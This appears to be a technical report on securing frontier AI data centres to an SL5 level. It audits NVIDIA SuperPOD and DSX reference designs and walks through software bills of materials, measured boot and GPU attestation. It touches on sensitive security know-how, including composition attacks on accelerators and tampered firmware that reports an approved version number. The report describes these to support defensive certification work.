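The rule on encryptors is meant to prevent a flaw in one product from exposing the link. Thiergart and colleagues define different suppliers as different manufacturers. But two manufacturers might use the same encryption chip or software library, and then one flaw could defeat both products. The bill of materials should therefore list each encryptor's chip and library as well as its brand. Blocking all traffic on failure makes the link less reliable, and the Task Force has yet to decide what kind of backup to require.

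The memory test has a different limitation. The draft asks operators to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. This can reveal a design fault, because every chip of that model has it, but it is much less likely to find a few chips that were altered in transit. If 10 accelerators in a delivery of 10,000 have been altered, a random sample of 100 will miss all of them about 90 per cent of the time. The operator needs some other check for tampering, such as physical inspection, and the certificate shouldn't present the sample test as evidence that the delivery is free of tampering.

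### Requirements that no product meets

As of March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues knew of no accelerator on sale that met the whole requirement in the table's third row. An SL5 accelerator has to protect a model even when an attacker controls the server around it. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips can isolate their memory and check the code they run, but they depend on a protected area in the server's main processor to do so. If an attacker compromises that processor, the accelerator's protection may fail too. Vendors also don't promise protection against physical attacks, whereas an SL5 attacker might tamper with the hardware.

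Commercial products also lack a defence against what the draft calls composition attacks. Even if an accelerator checks that each operation has a valid signature, an attacker who controls the server can arrange permitted operations in an order that leaks the data. The accelerator's firmware could prevent this by accepting only approved sequences. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, does this and also removes the need to trust the main processor. Alternatively, developers could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that no combination of them leaks anything. This would not require the chip maker's help, but it would make the software more complicated.

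Newer products may close part of the gap. VentureBeat has reported on encryption across whole racks in NVIDIA's Rubin generation, which may help meet the requirement to encrypt all traffic between accelerators. Encrypted links alone would not protect a chip from someone who can physically probe it, however. Chip makers have to include further security features before they send a design to the factory, so Thiergart and colleagues advise developers to negotiate years ahead and write the features into purchase contracts.

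A reference design written today can't specify a part that doesn't exist. One option is to certify the design against a weaker attacker, such as one who can take over a server remotely but can't enter the building. Another is to rely less on the accelerator by using fixed software and very few connections, which may be why RAND considers existing technology sufficient for inference. The worst option would be to list the best available chip and mark the requirement as met, because every site that copied the design would inherit a false certificate.

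### Whether such designs would slow research too much

A developer might agree with all these requirements in principle but refuse to adopt them because its competitors would move faster. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues raise the general concern that overly strict security rules could limit innovation. The Institute for Security and Technology also accepts that reaching SL5 without losing productivity would take unprecedented coordination across the industry.

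The Task Force's main reply is that the strictest rules apply only to work that touches the weights. In the wider SL5 Network, researchers can prototype quickly, and AI models can run experiments with code that no human has fully reviewed, as long as the experiments stay on confined machines. A model inside an enclave can also send out a short plan for a weaker model to execute, which uses little bandwidth. The Task Force expects developers to gain more from their models' internal research than from serving customers, so the loss of outside connections may matter less over time.

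This is a reasonable answer for experiments on small models, but it works less well for researchers who need the weights. Interpretability researchers study how a model works internally, in some cases to make models safer. They typically write a short script, look at the result and change the script. The draft forbids interactive coding inside enclaves, so each change would have to go through testing and signing, and these researchers would be among those who lose the most time.

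Training across several sites would suffer even more. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects distant data centres with dedicated fibre to train a model together in near real time. The SL5 draft forbids network connections between enclaves and offers a speculative alternative, in which sites could exchange their training updates once a day on physical drives. A developer that can't find enough power for a whole training run in one place would have to change how it trains or give up SL5. The Task Force lists this among its main open questions and asks whether several encryptors in series could make a long-distance link safe enough.

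Outside data would also arrive more slowly. It has to wait in a physically separate area while automated tools screen it for poisoned training examples and other hostile content, and people review what the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best current tools cannot stop a sophisticated attacker, so researchers would accept the delay without being sure that it improves security. An inspector could confirm that the separate area exists, but no available test could establish that the screening works.

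Vetting staff raises similar doubts. The draft relies on background checks a private company can lawfully run, and its first open question is whether these checks can ever be enough against a state. If they can't, developers will need the government's help, and waiting for clearances could delay research more than any of the technical rules.

Nobody appears to have measured how much the SL5 rules would slow work down, so both the objection and the reply rest on judgement. A developer could test this fairly cheaply, since neither signed code nor a capped outbound link needs a shielded building or a new chip. One research team could work with both for a month, and the developer could compare the team's output with that of its colleagues.

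## Specifying the hardware, power and cooling

A large AI cluster contains tens of thousands of parts, but most of the quantities follow from a few choices, such as how many accelerators each server holds and how many ports each switch has. Anyone who knows those choices can recalculate the quantities and check the parts list for mistakes. NVIDIA's DGX SuperPOD is a good design to practise on because its published parts list includes quantities and part numbers.

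In July 2025 NVIDIA (2025) published a SuperPOD design based on its DGX B300 server, which holds eight GPUs. The design centres on a cluster of eight scalable units, each with 72 servers, which is the largest size that NVIDIA describes as fully tested. NVIDIA (2026) describes a successor for its next generation of GPUs, Rubin, in a document dated 20 April 2026. The successor keeps the eight-GPU server and the 72-server unit, but it uses liquid cooling and has been tested up to 16 units, according to NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD*.

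### Deriving the network

Eight units of 72 servers make 576 servers and 4,608 GPUs. Each GPU has its own 800-gigabit port onto the compute fabric, so the servers need 4,608 links.

Those links run to a first layer of switches, called leaves. A second layer, called spines, connects the leaves to one another. NVIDIA specifies a non-blocking fabric, in which each leaf has as much capacity towards the spines as towards the servers. NVIDIA's catalogue of tested networking products lists the chosen switch with 144 ports, so 72 on each leaf face the servers and 72 face the spines. The 4,608 server links therefore need 64 leaf switches (4,608 ÷ 72), and another 4,608 links connect the leaves to the spines.

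The port count probably also explains why a scalable unit has 72 servers. In this rail-optimised arrangement, NVIDIA connects the first GPU in each of the 72 servers to one leaf, the second GPU in each to another, and so on. Eight leaves then serve one unit with no ports left over. Traffic between GPUs in the same position in different servers passes through only one leaf, while all other traffic between servers also crosses a spine.

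NVIDIA lists 36 spine switches, although 32 would have enough ports for the 4,608 links. The likely reason is that each leaf should spread its 72 upward links evenly across the spines, and 72 is not divisible by 32. With 36 spines, each leaf has two links to each spine, and 16 ports on every spine stay empty. The same rule produces the 4, 8 and 18 spines that NVIDIA lists for one, two and four units.

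In this layout, a spine with 144 ports can connect to at most 144 leaves, enough for 18 units, so a larger cluster needs a third layer of switches. NVIDIA says a SuperPOD can grow beyond 72 units, but its table of switches and cables stops at 18. A certifier can't treat a 72-unit cluster as nine copies of the tested one, because the tested cluster has no third layer.

NVIDIA advises buyers who want fewer servers than a full unit to install all of the unit's switches and the cables between them, so that traffic follows the same routes as in the complete design. The ports for the missing servers stay empty.

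### Deriving the racks and their power

NVIDIA puts four B300 servers in a rack, so 576 servers fill 144 racks. At about 56 kilowatts each, those racks draw roughly 8.1 megawatts. That figure excludes cooling and another 48 racks for switches and management equipment.

The figure of 56 kilowatts per rack may also be slightly low. NVIDIA's guide to the B300 server lists a power consumption of 14.5 kilowatts and a maximum of 15. Four servers would then draw 58 to 60 kilowatts, and the whole cluster 8.4 to 8.6 megawatts. A supply of exactly 56 kilowatts per rack would be about 7 per cent short if every server reached its maximum at once. This is more likely in a training cluster than in an office data centre because all the servers work on the same job. A reference design should list the expected load and the maximum separately and specify which one the building must supply.

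The room must also suit the servers. Each server moves about 42 cubic metres of air a minute with its fans at 70 per cent, and needs incoming air between 10 and 30 degrees Celsius. Four servers weigh 672 kilograms without the rack. NVIDIA allows customers to put fewer servers in each rack if the building can't supply enough power or cooling, but with two per rack, the cluster would need 288 racks, more power strips and probably longer cables.

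NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* puts eight Rubin servers in a rack that draws about 225 kilowatts, so 576 servers need 72 racks and 16.2 megawatts. This is twice the power of the earlier B300 design in half the space. A hall built for the B300 design would have enough floor space for the Rubin design, but it would need twice the power supply and new pipes for liquid cooling.

### Checking the published list

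The table below compares quantities derived this way with those NVIDIA published for the B300 design. All rows except the last are for eight scalable units.

| Item | Calculation | Derived | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf switches | 4,608 links ÷ 72 ports | 64 | 64 |
| Spine switches | 72 upward links per leaf, two to each spine | 36 | 36 |
| Transceivers in the servers | One per GPU | 4,608 | 4,608 |
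| Twin-port transceivers in the leaves, facing servers | 4,608 links ÷ 2 | 2,304 | **2,034** |
| Twin-port transceivers between leaves and spines | 4,608 links × 2 ends ÷ 2 | 4,608 | 4,608 |
| Racks for servers | 576 ÷ 4 | 144 | 144 |
| Power strips for those racks | 144 × 3 | 432 | 432 |
| Server transceivers for InfiniBand storage | 576 × 2 | 1,152 | **512** |
| GPUs in 18 units | 1,296 servers × 8 | 10,368 | **9,216** |

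Transceivers are the plug-in modules that turn electrical signals into light for the fibre cables. Each switch transceiver has two ports, so 4,608 links need 2,304 transceivers on the leaf side. NVIDIA's figure is 2,034, which appears to have two digits swapped. A buyer who ordered 2,034 would be 270 modules short and could not connect 540 GPUs, almost a whole scalable unit.

The wrong GPU count likely has a different cause. Sixteen units contain exactly 9,216 GPUs, so somebody probably changed a row for 16 units into one for 18 and missed that cell. The cable count in the same row, 10,368, is correct.

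The storage error appears to come from copying. NVIDIA offers two storage networks, one Ethernet and one InfiniBand. For 576 servers, the Ethernet list has 1,152 transceivers for the servers' storage adapters, two per server, but the InfiniBand list has only 512, which is the right number for 256 servers. NVIDIA's *Major Components* for a sister design of that size lists the same 512 transceivers, 648 cables and 16 server-side switches. If a buyer followed the InfiniBand list for 576 servers, more than half of them would have no connection to the main storage.

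Counting parts can't find every mistake. NVIDIA's catalogue describes the transceivers in the compute fabric as single-mode, but the cable listed with them is a 30-metre multimode fibre, according to NVIDIA's *Validated and Supported Cables and Modules*. Single-mode transceivers are not designed to work with multimode fibre, which has a much wider core. The compute fabric's cable count of 9,216 is correct, but every cable has this part number, which is probably wrong. The part number for the servers' transceivers also contains the letter O where the catalogue has a zero. A person would hardly notice, but ordering software might reject it.

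The storage requirement is also ambiguous. In one passage NVIDIA asks for more than 80 gigabytes per second for each server, but its table of guidelines lists 80 gigabytes per second as a good read speed for a whole unit of 72 servers. The table is more plausible, since it gives 250 gigabytes per second per unit as the better option. Storage speed matters because training stops while the cluster saves a checkpoint. At the two write speeds NVIDIA suggests for eight units, 320 and 992 gigabytes per second, saving a 10-terabyte checkpoint would take about 31 or 10 seconds.

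Another inconsistency would affect a security certificate. NVIDIA says the network for the management controllers connects devices that "should be physically isolated from users", but then describes that network as sharing physical switches with the users' network and separated from it by software. This is weaker protection than separate switches. In the Rubin design, NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* promises a physically isolated management path but also describes the management network as an overlay on the shared Ethernet fabric. An inspector would have to trace the cables to find out which description is correct.

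### Whether later versions correct the errors

NVIDIA repeated the transceiver error in the next generation. As of January 2026, the web version of the B300 list, *Major Components*, still gave the quantity as 2,034. The list for the Rubin design, also titled *Major Components*, has new part numbers for the transceivers but the same quantity, so NVIDIA evidently updated the parts without recalculating how many were needed.

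As of May 2026, NVIDIA had not corrected the number of GPUs in the B300 table in the web version of *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*. The last row of the Rubin table is consistent, listing 16 units with 1,152 servers and 9,216 GPUs.

The Rubin documents also contain new mistakes. NVIDIA lists 144 racks for 576 servers, as in the B300 design, although each rack now holds eight servers, so 72 would be enough. The same list includes 288 power shelves, which supply the racks with direct current. Each rack takes four, so that is also the right number for 72 racks. The storage section still lists transceivers for the previous generation's network adapter.

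NVIDIA also gives two figures for the number of spine switches in a 16-unit Rubin cluster, 64 on one page and 72 on another. Sixty-four switches have exactly enough ports, but each leaf switch could not spread its 72 links evenly across them. With 72 spines, each leaf has one link to every spine, so 72 is probably the intended number.

The most consequential discrepancy may be in the power supply. A Rubin rack draws about 225 kilowatts. Its four power shelves can each deliver 110 kilowatts, but NVIDIA arranges them in two pairs so that either pair can take over if the other fails. One pair delivers 220 kilowatts, so if both figures are accurate, a fully loaded rack would exceed its backup supply by 5 kilowatts. The 225 figure may be rounded up, but a certifier needs to know whether the backup supply is large enough.

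Mistakes like these probably cause few problems for NVIDIA's own customers, because NVIDIA leads the installation and its engineers would notice 270 missing transceivers. They cause more trouble for an outside inspector. An inspector checking against the published list would find a discrepancy in a working cluster with 2,304 transceivers, but none in a cluster with 540 unconnected GPUs.

### How much the list really fixes

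The published list is not final, although NVIDIA describes the SuperPOD as a product with a specific bill of materials. NVIDIA labels the entries "representative of the configuration" and says the actual design must determine the final list. The part numbers appear under the heading "Recommended Model".

The switches, transceivers and cables of the compute fabric each have one NVIDIA part number and no stated alternative. For the racks, NVIDIA names a Legrand model "or equivalent", and it does the same for the power strips. It doesn't define equivalence, so a buyer can't tell whether a substitute has to match the original's size, electrical rating, monitoring software or all of these. The B300 list gives no model number for the seven servers that run the management software and requires only that Dell has validated them. Customers provide a few of the transceivers for outside connections,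 and a certified storage partner chooses the storage equipment and its capacity.

The design specifies parts roughly as tightly as a performance claim requires. A different switch could slow the whole cluster, but a different rack wouldn't affect its speed. For a security claim, some of the most loosely specified parts are among the most sensitive. A power strip with a network port has its own firmware and sits on the management network, and the management servers can control every machine in the cluster. To base a security certificate on this design, a drafter would have to replace "or equivalent" with named models and firmware versions, or at least with a test that a substitute must pass.

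NVIDIA does not promise that the B300 document is accurate or complete, and reserves the right to change it without notice. The document is numbered version 1 but also labelled "Release latest". A certificate should refer to a frozen copy with a date and version number, because otherwise the owner of the design could change what the certificate means after the certifier has signed it.

The certifier therefore needs the final list for the particular cluster as well as the published one. The final list would contain one of the two storage networks, the actual cable lengths and the models the buyer chose where the design allowed a choice. It should also include spare parts. NVIDIA lists exactly one server transceiver for every port, so the operator would have to find a replacement after the first failure, and a technician in a hurry might install any part that fits.

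### Lists that software can check

NVIDIA publishes its list as a table for people to read. A design owner could avoid most of the errors above by publishing the list as structured data, with a formula for each quantity instead of a typed number. For example, the entry for the leaf transceivers would contain the part number, the fibre type, the permitted substitutes (none) and the formula "servers × GPUs per server ÷ 2". Software would then calculate that 576 servers need 2,304 transceivers, and recalculate the quantity whenever the number of servers changed.

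Software could use such a list for several other checks. It could look up every part number in the manufacturer's catalogue, which would catch the letter O. It could compare the fibre type of each cable with that of the transceivers at both ends. It could also add up the power of the servers in a rack and compare the total with the supply that remains after a failure. The software need not be advanced, but each check needs data that are currently in separate documents, such as the server's maximum power or the number of ports on a switch.

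Calculating a list with software can hide mistakes in the inputs. When people type each number separately, a mistake often shows up as a contradiction, as with the 144 racks and the power shelves for only 72. If software calculated both from the same wrong input, such as four servers per rack, the numbers would be consistent but wrong. Somebody therefore still has to compare the list with a real cluster. The simplest way is to build the first one, count every part and correct the rules until the calculated list matches.

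### Extending the design to the building

The SuperPOD list does not extend beyond the racks, and the customer provides the building and its control system. In March 2026 NVIDIA released a broader plan, the Vera Rubin DSX AI Factory reference design ("AI factory" is NVIDIA's term for a large AI data centre). NVIDIA (2026) describes it as a guide to designing, building and operating the computing, network and storage equipment, with advice for partners on power, cooling and control systems. It also covers civil, structural and architectural work, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia DSX gives infrastructure builds a formula to create AI factories*.

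Planning the building and the cluster together makes sense when the electricity supply limits both. Supermicro, a server manufacturer, sells a unit of 1,152 Rubin GPUs for each 5 megawatts of supply. Its *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for 227 kilowatts per 72-GPU rack. At that power, the unit's 16 racks would use about 3.6 megawatts, leaving 1.4 megawatts for everything else, such as storage and pumps. If the cooling equipment used more than expected, the operator would have to run fewer GPUs or run them more slowly.

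NVIDIA relies heavily on simulation to check these plans. Partners supply digital models of their generators, pumps and electrical equipment, and a builder combines them into a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the whole site. The cloud company CoreWeave uses simulated sites to rehearse operations before its hardware arrives. Simulation can reveal an overloaded circuit or a badly cooled corner while changes are still cheap, but it does not validate a design the way building and testing the system does. The results depend on the numbers engineers enter. If they enter 56 kilowatts for a rack that can draw 60, cooling that is too small will appear sufficient.

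Nscale, a cloud company, and Caterpillar, which makes generators, are using the Rubin designs to build a multi-gigawatt site in West Virginia. Until such a site has run at full load, the evidence for the complete DSX design will come more from simulations and component tests than from operating experience.

NVIDIA launched DSX POD, a Vera Rubin reference architecture, at its Berlin conference in October 2026. DCD's *Nvidia launches DSX POD* reports NVIDIA's claim that the design will make data centres use water and energy more efficiently. Water and energy efficiency both depend strongly on the local climate and cooling method, so a buyer would need to know the conditions behind any figure before writing it into a certificate.

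The DSX software creates a security problem because it adds links across the boundary of the protected area. DSX Exchange passes signals between the computing equipment and the power and cooling plant. DSX Flex connects the site to electricity grid services so that the cluster can reduce its demand when power is short. Both are useful to an operator with a limited power supply, but an attacker might use them to carry data out or to interrupt the power. A drafter could easily overlook these links because they belong to the building. To reduce these risks, the drafter could omit DSX Flex altogether, or send only a simple power limit into the site through a one-way data diode.

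### Testing batteries and cooling units

On 21 September 2026 NVIDIA introduced DSX Ready, a programme that qualifies power and cooling products for use with its reference designs. It began with large battery systems and coolant distribution units, which pump liquid to the racks and transfer its heat to the building's water. The first approved batteries come from Hitachi Energy, LG Energy Solution and Tesla, and the first cooling units from LG Electronics, LiquidStack and Vertiv, according to International Business Times Australia's *Nvidia Launches DSX Ready Certification Program*.

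AI clusters need batteries to smooth swings in power demand as well as to cover power cuts. Thousands of accelerators can start and stop work together, so demand may rise or fall faster than a generator can follow. A battery system can absorb or supply the difference. NVIDIA's *Designing Production-Ready Battery Energy Storage Systems for AI Factories* adds that a site with a well-designed battery may get its grid connection sooner, because the utility sees a steadier and more controllable load.

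Battery suppliers run a set of tests and send the data to NVIDIA for review. The tests cover four abilities:

- Responding quickly when the site's demand changes.
- Limiting the current predictably when demand exceeds what the equipment can deliver.
- Continuing to operate during a brief drop in grid voltage. If a large site disconnected at every dip, the sudden loss of load could make the disturbance worse.
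- Supplying the site alone when it is cut off from the grid.

Suppliers test their cooling units with a self-qualification suite. One supplier's press release gives an idea of NVIDIA's requirements. In August 2026, shortly before DSX Ready began, Nautilus Data Technologies (2026) announced that NVIDIA had validated its cooling unit after tests against more than 100 technical requirements. Nautilus says that the unit removed over 4.1 megawatts of heat with both pumps running, and rates it at 3.2 megawatts with capacity in reserve. The company also says that earlier tests covered pressures of 2.5 to 4.5 bar and flows above 5,000 litres a minute.

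Nautilus also reports an approach temperature of 2 degrees, compared with 4.8 degrees for competing systems. The approach temperature is how much warmer the liquid sent to the racks is than the building's water. If the racks accept liquid at up to 45 degrees, the Nautilus unit could use water at 43 degrees, while a competing unit would need water at about 40. In a hot climate, those 3 degrees might determine whether the site needs chillers. The approach temperature normally rises as a unit removes more heat, so a design should specify it at full load and at a stated flow.

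Small errors in the rack specification can change how many of these units a site needs. If liquid removes all the heat from the 72 racks of the Rubin design, a load of 225 kilowatts per rack totals 16.2 megawatts and requires six units rated at 3.2 megawatts. At 220 kilowatts per rack, the limit of the backup power supply, five would be enough. With Vertiv's approved unit, which is rated at 2.3 megawatts, the site would need eight units at 225 kilowatts per rack and seven at 220.

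DSX Ready applies to products, not sites, and NVIDIA states that qualification does not replace each site's own engineering and validation. According to its article on batteries, engineers who want to predict how a site will behave have to model how fast its computing load can change, how its backup supplies and generators operate, when its safety devices disconnect equipment and how they reconnect it. A battery supplier can't test most of this in a factory because it differs from site to site. For example, a dip in grid voltage might make a site's backup supplies take over the whole load. The battery may handle the dip exactly as it did in the test, but if every backup supply then returns its load to the grid in the same second, the jump in demand could cause a second disturbance, even though all the equipment is qualified.

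The published test descriptions do not mention security. They don't cover whether an attacker could alter a battery's firmware or send false commands to a cooling pump, although either could shut down a cluster. A certifier supporting a security claim could accept DSX Ready as evidence that the equipment works, but would have to examine its firmware, suppliers and network connections separately.

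### Prefabricated power and cooling

Builders can avoid some on-site work by buying power and cooling equipment as prefabricated modules. Vertiv is developing one such product, OneCore Rubin DSX, for NVIDIA's reference design. NVIDIA says that Vertiv and the construction company Bechtel build and test modules in a factory before delivering them. In CIO Africa's *Vertiv Brings Converged Physical Infrastructure to NVIDIA Vera Rubin DSX AI Factories*, Vertiv's head of products says the aim is to turn separate products into "converged, simulation-ready physical systems".

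The main selling point is speed, and the evidence for it comes from the vendors. NVIDIA says that the modules significantly reduce construction time but gives no figure. It also estimates that the SuperPOD's scalable units cut deployment from months to weeks, but does not name the projects it compared. Nautilus quotes 15 weeks from order to delivery for its cooling unit. None of these estimates includes the wait for a grid connection, which can take much longer than assembling equipment.

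Modules also help a certifier, because a factory can test each copy with the same instruments and procedure. Factory testing is best at catching faults inside the module, such as a leaking joint or a badly wired pump. Transport can then loosen connections, and workers on site still have to join the module to local water and power. The operator therefore needs a second test after installation, at full load and with the local water at its warmest expected temperature. If the site opens in winter, that test may have to wait until summer or use heaters to warm the water.

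## Specifying the software and checking that a cluster matches it

The software in a bill of materials is harder to check than the hardware. An inspector can read a part number off a label, but can identify a server's firmware only by using other software, which an attacker may also have altered.

### What the list has to fix

A complete list covers every layer of the software stack. The version numbers in the table below come from two lists for Mission Control, NVIDIA's cluster-management software. NVIDIA issued one in April for version 2.3 (NVIDIA, 2026) and another for version 2.3.1. The numbers show how much detail is needed, but NVIDIA may not have tested them together.

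| Layer | What the list should name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Device firmware | Version for every network card, switch, management controller and power supply | ConnectX-8 network card, 40.47.2556 |
| BIOS, which starts the server | Version and security settings | B300 server, 01.00.08 |
| Host operating system and kernel | Both versions and the kernel's start-up options | DGX OS 7.4, kernel 6.8.0-90-generic |
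| Drivers and toolkit | Exact releases | GPU driver 580.126.16 |
| Collective library | Version and tuning settings | One NCCL release and its configuration file |
| Container images, which package a program with its libraries | A digest (a fingerprint of the contents) for each image | Not a movable label such as "latest" |
| Scheduler | Version and configuration | One Slurm release and its rules on who may run what |
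| Training framework or inference server | Version and the libraries it needs | One PyTorch or vLLM release |

The list needs settings as well as versions because settings can make the same software safe or unsafe. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe two protected GPU modes. In the full mode, the GPU turns off its performance counters because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing. The developers' mode still encrypts the GPU's traffic but leaves the counters on. An inspector who checked only the firmware and driver versions could miss the difference. A wrong setting can also slow a cluster down without producing an error.

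Entries such as "1.6.0 or later" are risky because they can allow a faulty version. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that version 1.6.0 of the firmware for its Hopper servers can make a GPU disappear from the server during start-up in one protected mode. NVIDIA recommends 1.7.0 for that mode.

The SuperPOD's bill of materials falls well short of this standard. The software table from NVIDIA (2025) lists five products (Mission Control, AI Enterprise, Magnum IO, NGC and Slurm) but no versions. Two clusters could match that table while running software released years apart.

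The Mission Control lists fill much of this gap, but they don't always give a single version. In an earlier list for version 2.0, NVIDIA gave three compatible GPU drivers: 570.172.08, 580.95.05 and 580.105.08. All three may work, but a certificate should name the one the testers used.

### NVIDIA's design for confidential inference

NVIDIA publishes a more detailed bill of materials in a narrower reference architecture, updated in June 2026, for running a developer's proprietary model on a customer's own servers. According to its *Introduction*, the developer wants to keep the model's weights secret, while the customer wants to keep its data on equipment it controls.

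The design relies on confidential computing, in which the processor and GPU protect a program's memory even from the server's administrator. The model runs inside a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the host server can't read. The model arrives encrypted, and a key-release service sends the decryption key only after the virtual machine has proved what software it is running.

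NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* divides the bill of materials into seven areas and assigns owners to each. The last column of the table below gives a likely result of a mistake in each area.

| Area | What to record | Owner | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server and accelerator hardware | Models and numbers of servers, processors and GPUs; memory, drives, network cards, switches, management network | Manufacturer or integrator, with NVIDIA and the platform operator | A part may not support confidential computing |
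| Firmware and host software | BIOS version, security settings, GPU firmware and mode, operating system, kernel, virtual-machine software | Manufacturer or integrator, and platform operator | The protection may exist but be switched off |
| Virtual machine | Image and its digest, virtual processors and memory, disk layout, launch command, method of measurement | Model provider, virtual-machine platform owner and platform operator | An altered image could leak the decrypted model |
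| Key-release services | Verifier, policy, key identifiers, audit arrangements | Virtual-machine platform provider and key-release authority | A lax policy could give the key to an unsafe machine |
| Workload | Encrypted model, signatures, start-up service, measurements | Model provider and software vendor | The machine could run an outdated or substituted model |
| Network and identity | Firewall rules, permitted outgoing addresses, certificates, destinations for logs | Platform operator and security team | Data could leave by an unplanned route |
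| Validation assets | Harmless sample key and model, tests that should pass or fail, expected errors | Manufacturer or integrator, and solution architects | Nobody could repeat the tests |

Because the owners are named, an inspector knows whom to ask, but a certifier would probably want one signatory for each area. The virtual machine has three owners, and each could assume that another had checked the launch command.

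The list has no entry for the collective library. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist*, for a related design based on Kubernetes, adds the GPU driver and CUDA toolkit but also omits the library. The image's digest covers any library inside it, so an inspector could detect a change, but would also need a list of the image's contents to know which version of the library it contains.

The checklist shows what the owners should record but doesn't give any versions. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* provides a partly completed example for a Dell server with eight RTX Pro 6000 GPUs. It gives an exact version (9.2.1) for QEMU, the software that runs the virtual machine. The driver entry is only "580+", which would allow three of the four driver versions mentioned above. The reader has to fill in several other values, including the BIOS version and the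 image's digest.

NVIDIA validated the Dell server with kernel 6.14, but its *Reference Implementations* recommends 6.17 or later. It recommends Ubuntu 24.04 for the host in one table but lists 25.10 or 26.04 in another, and it warns that 24.04's standard packages lack software the host needs. Its sample launch command for AMD processors assigns the virtual machine 32 gigabytes of memory in one place and 64 in another, so QEMU would probably refuse to start. A certifier should require the exact launch command used in the successful test.

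The validated example is also too small for a frontier model. It gives each virtual machine one GPU with about 96 gigabytes of memory, while a trillion-parameter model needs 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes assigning eight Blackwell GPUs to one virtual machine and encrypting the NVLink traffic between them. But NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* cautions that validation with one GPU generation, interconnect, driver or firmware version does not automatically cover another. A frontier developer would therefore need a new profile and new tests.

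### How a list becomes checkable

A version number is weak evidence of what is installed because altered firmware can report any number. Stronger evidence is a digest, a short number that a hash function such as SHA-512 calculates from the entire contents of a file. Changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest.

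Many devices can report digests of their own firmware. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists what a ConnectX-8 network card measures, including its firmware, four sets of configuration data and its hardware configuration. The card also reports whether anyone has applied a debugging token since the last reset. An older version of the report format has no field for these tokens, so an inspector has to know which version the card uses.

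The inspector then needs a trustworthy value to compare with each report. NVIDIA generates reference values when it builds a driver or GPU firmware, according to the *Introduction* to its reference-value service. It signs the values so that an attacker can't substitute others, and a verifier can check that NVIDIA hasn't revoked the signing certificate. If NVIDIA hasn't published a value for an installed version, the check fails. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users not to run that version if the problem persists.

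Measured boot extends the method to software that starts in stages. Before each stage runs, the previous one calculates its digest and adds it to a protected register:

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, d)$$

Here $R$ is the register's value, $d$ is the digest of the next stage, and $H$ is the hash function applied to the two values joined. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, so a malicious stage can't erase the record of its own loading. Because one altered stage changes every later value of the register, the inspector also needs the log of individual digests to find the stage that differs.

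Secure boot stops the server from running software that lacks a valid signature. It may still accept an old version with a known flaw, since the manufacturer signed that version too, but measured boot would reveal the old version.

In attestation, the hardware signs its measurements with a key that the verifier can trace to the manufacturer. The verifier first sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and the hardware includes it in the signed report. Without the nonce, an attacker could record a report from a healthy machine and resend it after altering the machine.

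### One node from power-on to key release

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* begins before anyone turns the server on. The model provider signs the virtual machine's image, encrypts the model, and gives the key-release service a policy that lists the acceptable measurements. A node like the Dell server then goes through these steps:

1. The operator turns on the server. Each GPU checks its identity key, which the manufacturer fused into the chip, and loads only firmware that NVIDIA signed. The server's BIOS checks the signature on the program that loads the operating system, and that program checks the kernel.
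2. The host server confirms that memory encryption and other protections are on, then puts the GPU into confidential mode. It may have to reset the GPU to do this.
3. The host starts the provider's virtual machine. The hardware measures how it was launched, so a different disk image or number of virtual processors would produce a different result.
4. The driver inside the virtual machine agrees on an encryption key with the GPU. From then on, they encrypt the data that passes between them.
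5. The verifier sends a nonce. Software in the virtual machine collects signed reports from the processor and the GPU, along with the machine's own measurements, and returns them with the nonce.
6. The verifier checks the signatures, nonce and certificates, then compares the measurements with the reference values.
7. If everything matches, the key-release service confirms who is asking and sends the model's key over an encrypted channel.
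8. The virtual machine decrypts the model inside protected memory and begins to answer requests.

Intel describes using two independent verifiers, its own for the processor and NVIDIA's for the GPU. A key-release policy for this setup has to require a passing result from both, because a genuine GPU could be attached to a compromised machine.

Whoever sets the reference values decides which machines can receive the model's key. If the customer could change those values, it could approve an altered image and obtain the model. NVIDIA therefore gives the model provider control of the policy for that key.

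A high-security site with no outside connection can't get reference values from NVIDIA's online service. NVIDIA advises such sites to store the values in advance, and it also offers a verifier that runs locally. The site then has to import certificate revocation updates regularly, or the local verifier will keep accepting revoked certificates.

### When one firmware image differs

Suppose one of the server's eight GPUs runs a different firmware image that reports the approved version number. The verifier might see the following results, with invented and shortened values:

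| Check | Expected | Reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | 81c4… | 81c4… | Match |
| Firmware version | Approved version | Approved version | Match |
| Firmware digest | 7c1e… | e04b… | **Mismatch** |
| Driver digest | 5a92… | 5a92… | Match |
| Confidential mode | On | On | Match |

The verifier rejects the report, and the virtual machine that uses this GPU doesn't receive the key. Since each virtual machine in the Dell example has its own GPU, the other seven can still pass. The operator should still take the whole server out of service. The GPU should have refused to run firmware without NVIDIA's signature, so someone may have bypassed that check. Staff can record the GPU's serial number, preserve the report, reload the approved image and request a new attestation with a fresh nonce. Even if the digest then matches, they have to find out where the other image came from.

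A mismatch doesn't always mean tampering. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA permanently disabled faulty memory channels so that customers could keep using the chips. The repair changed the GPUs' measurements, and drivers older than 550.127.05 treated the change as invalid, so genuine GPUs failed attestation. NVIDIA recommends upgrading the driver and suggests that customers who see failures before then refer their security teams to its advisory. Because the advisory can show only that a failure might be harmless, a certifier should wait for the GPU to pass with the newer driver.

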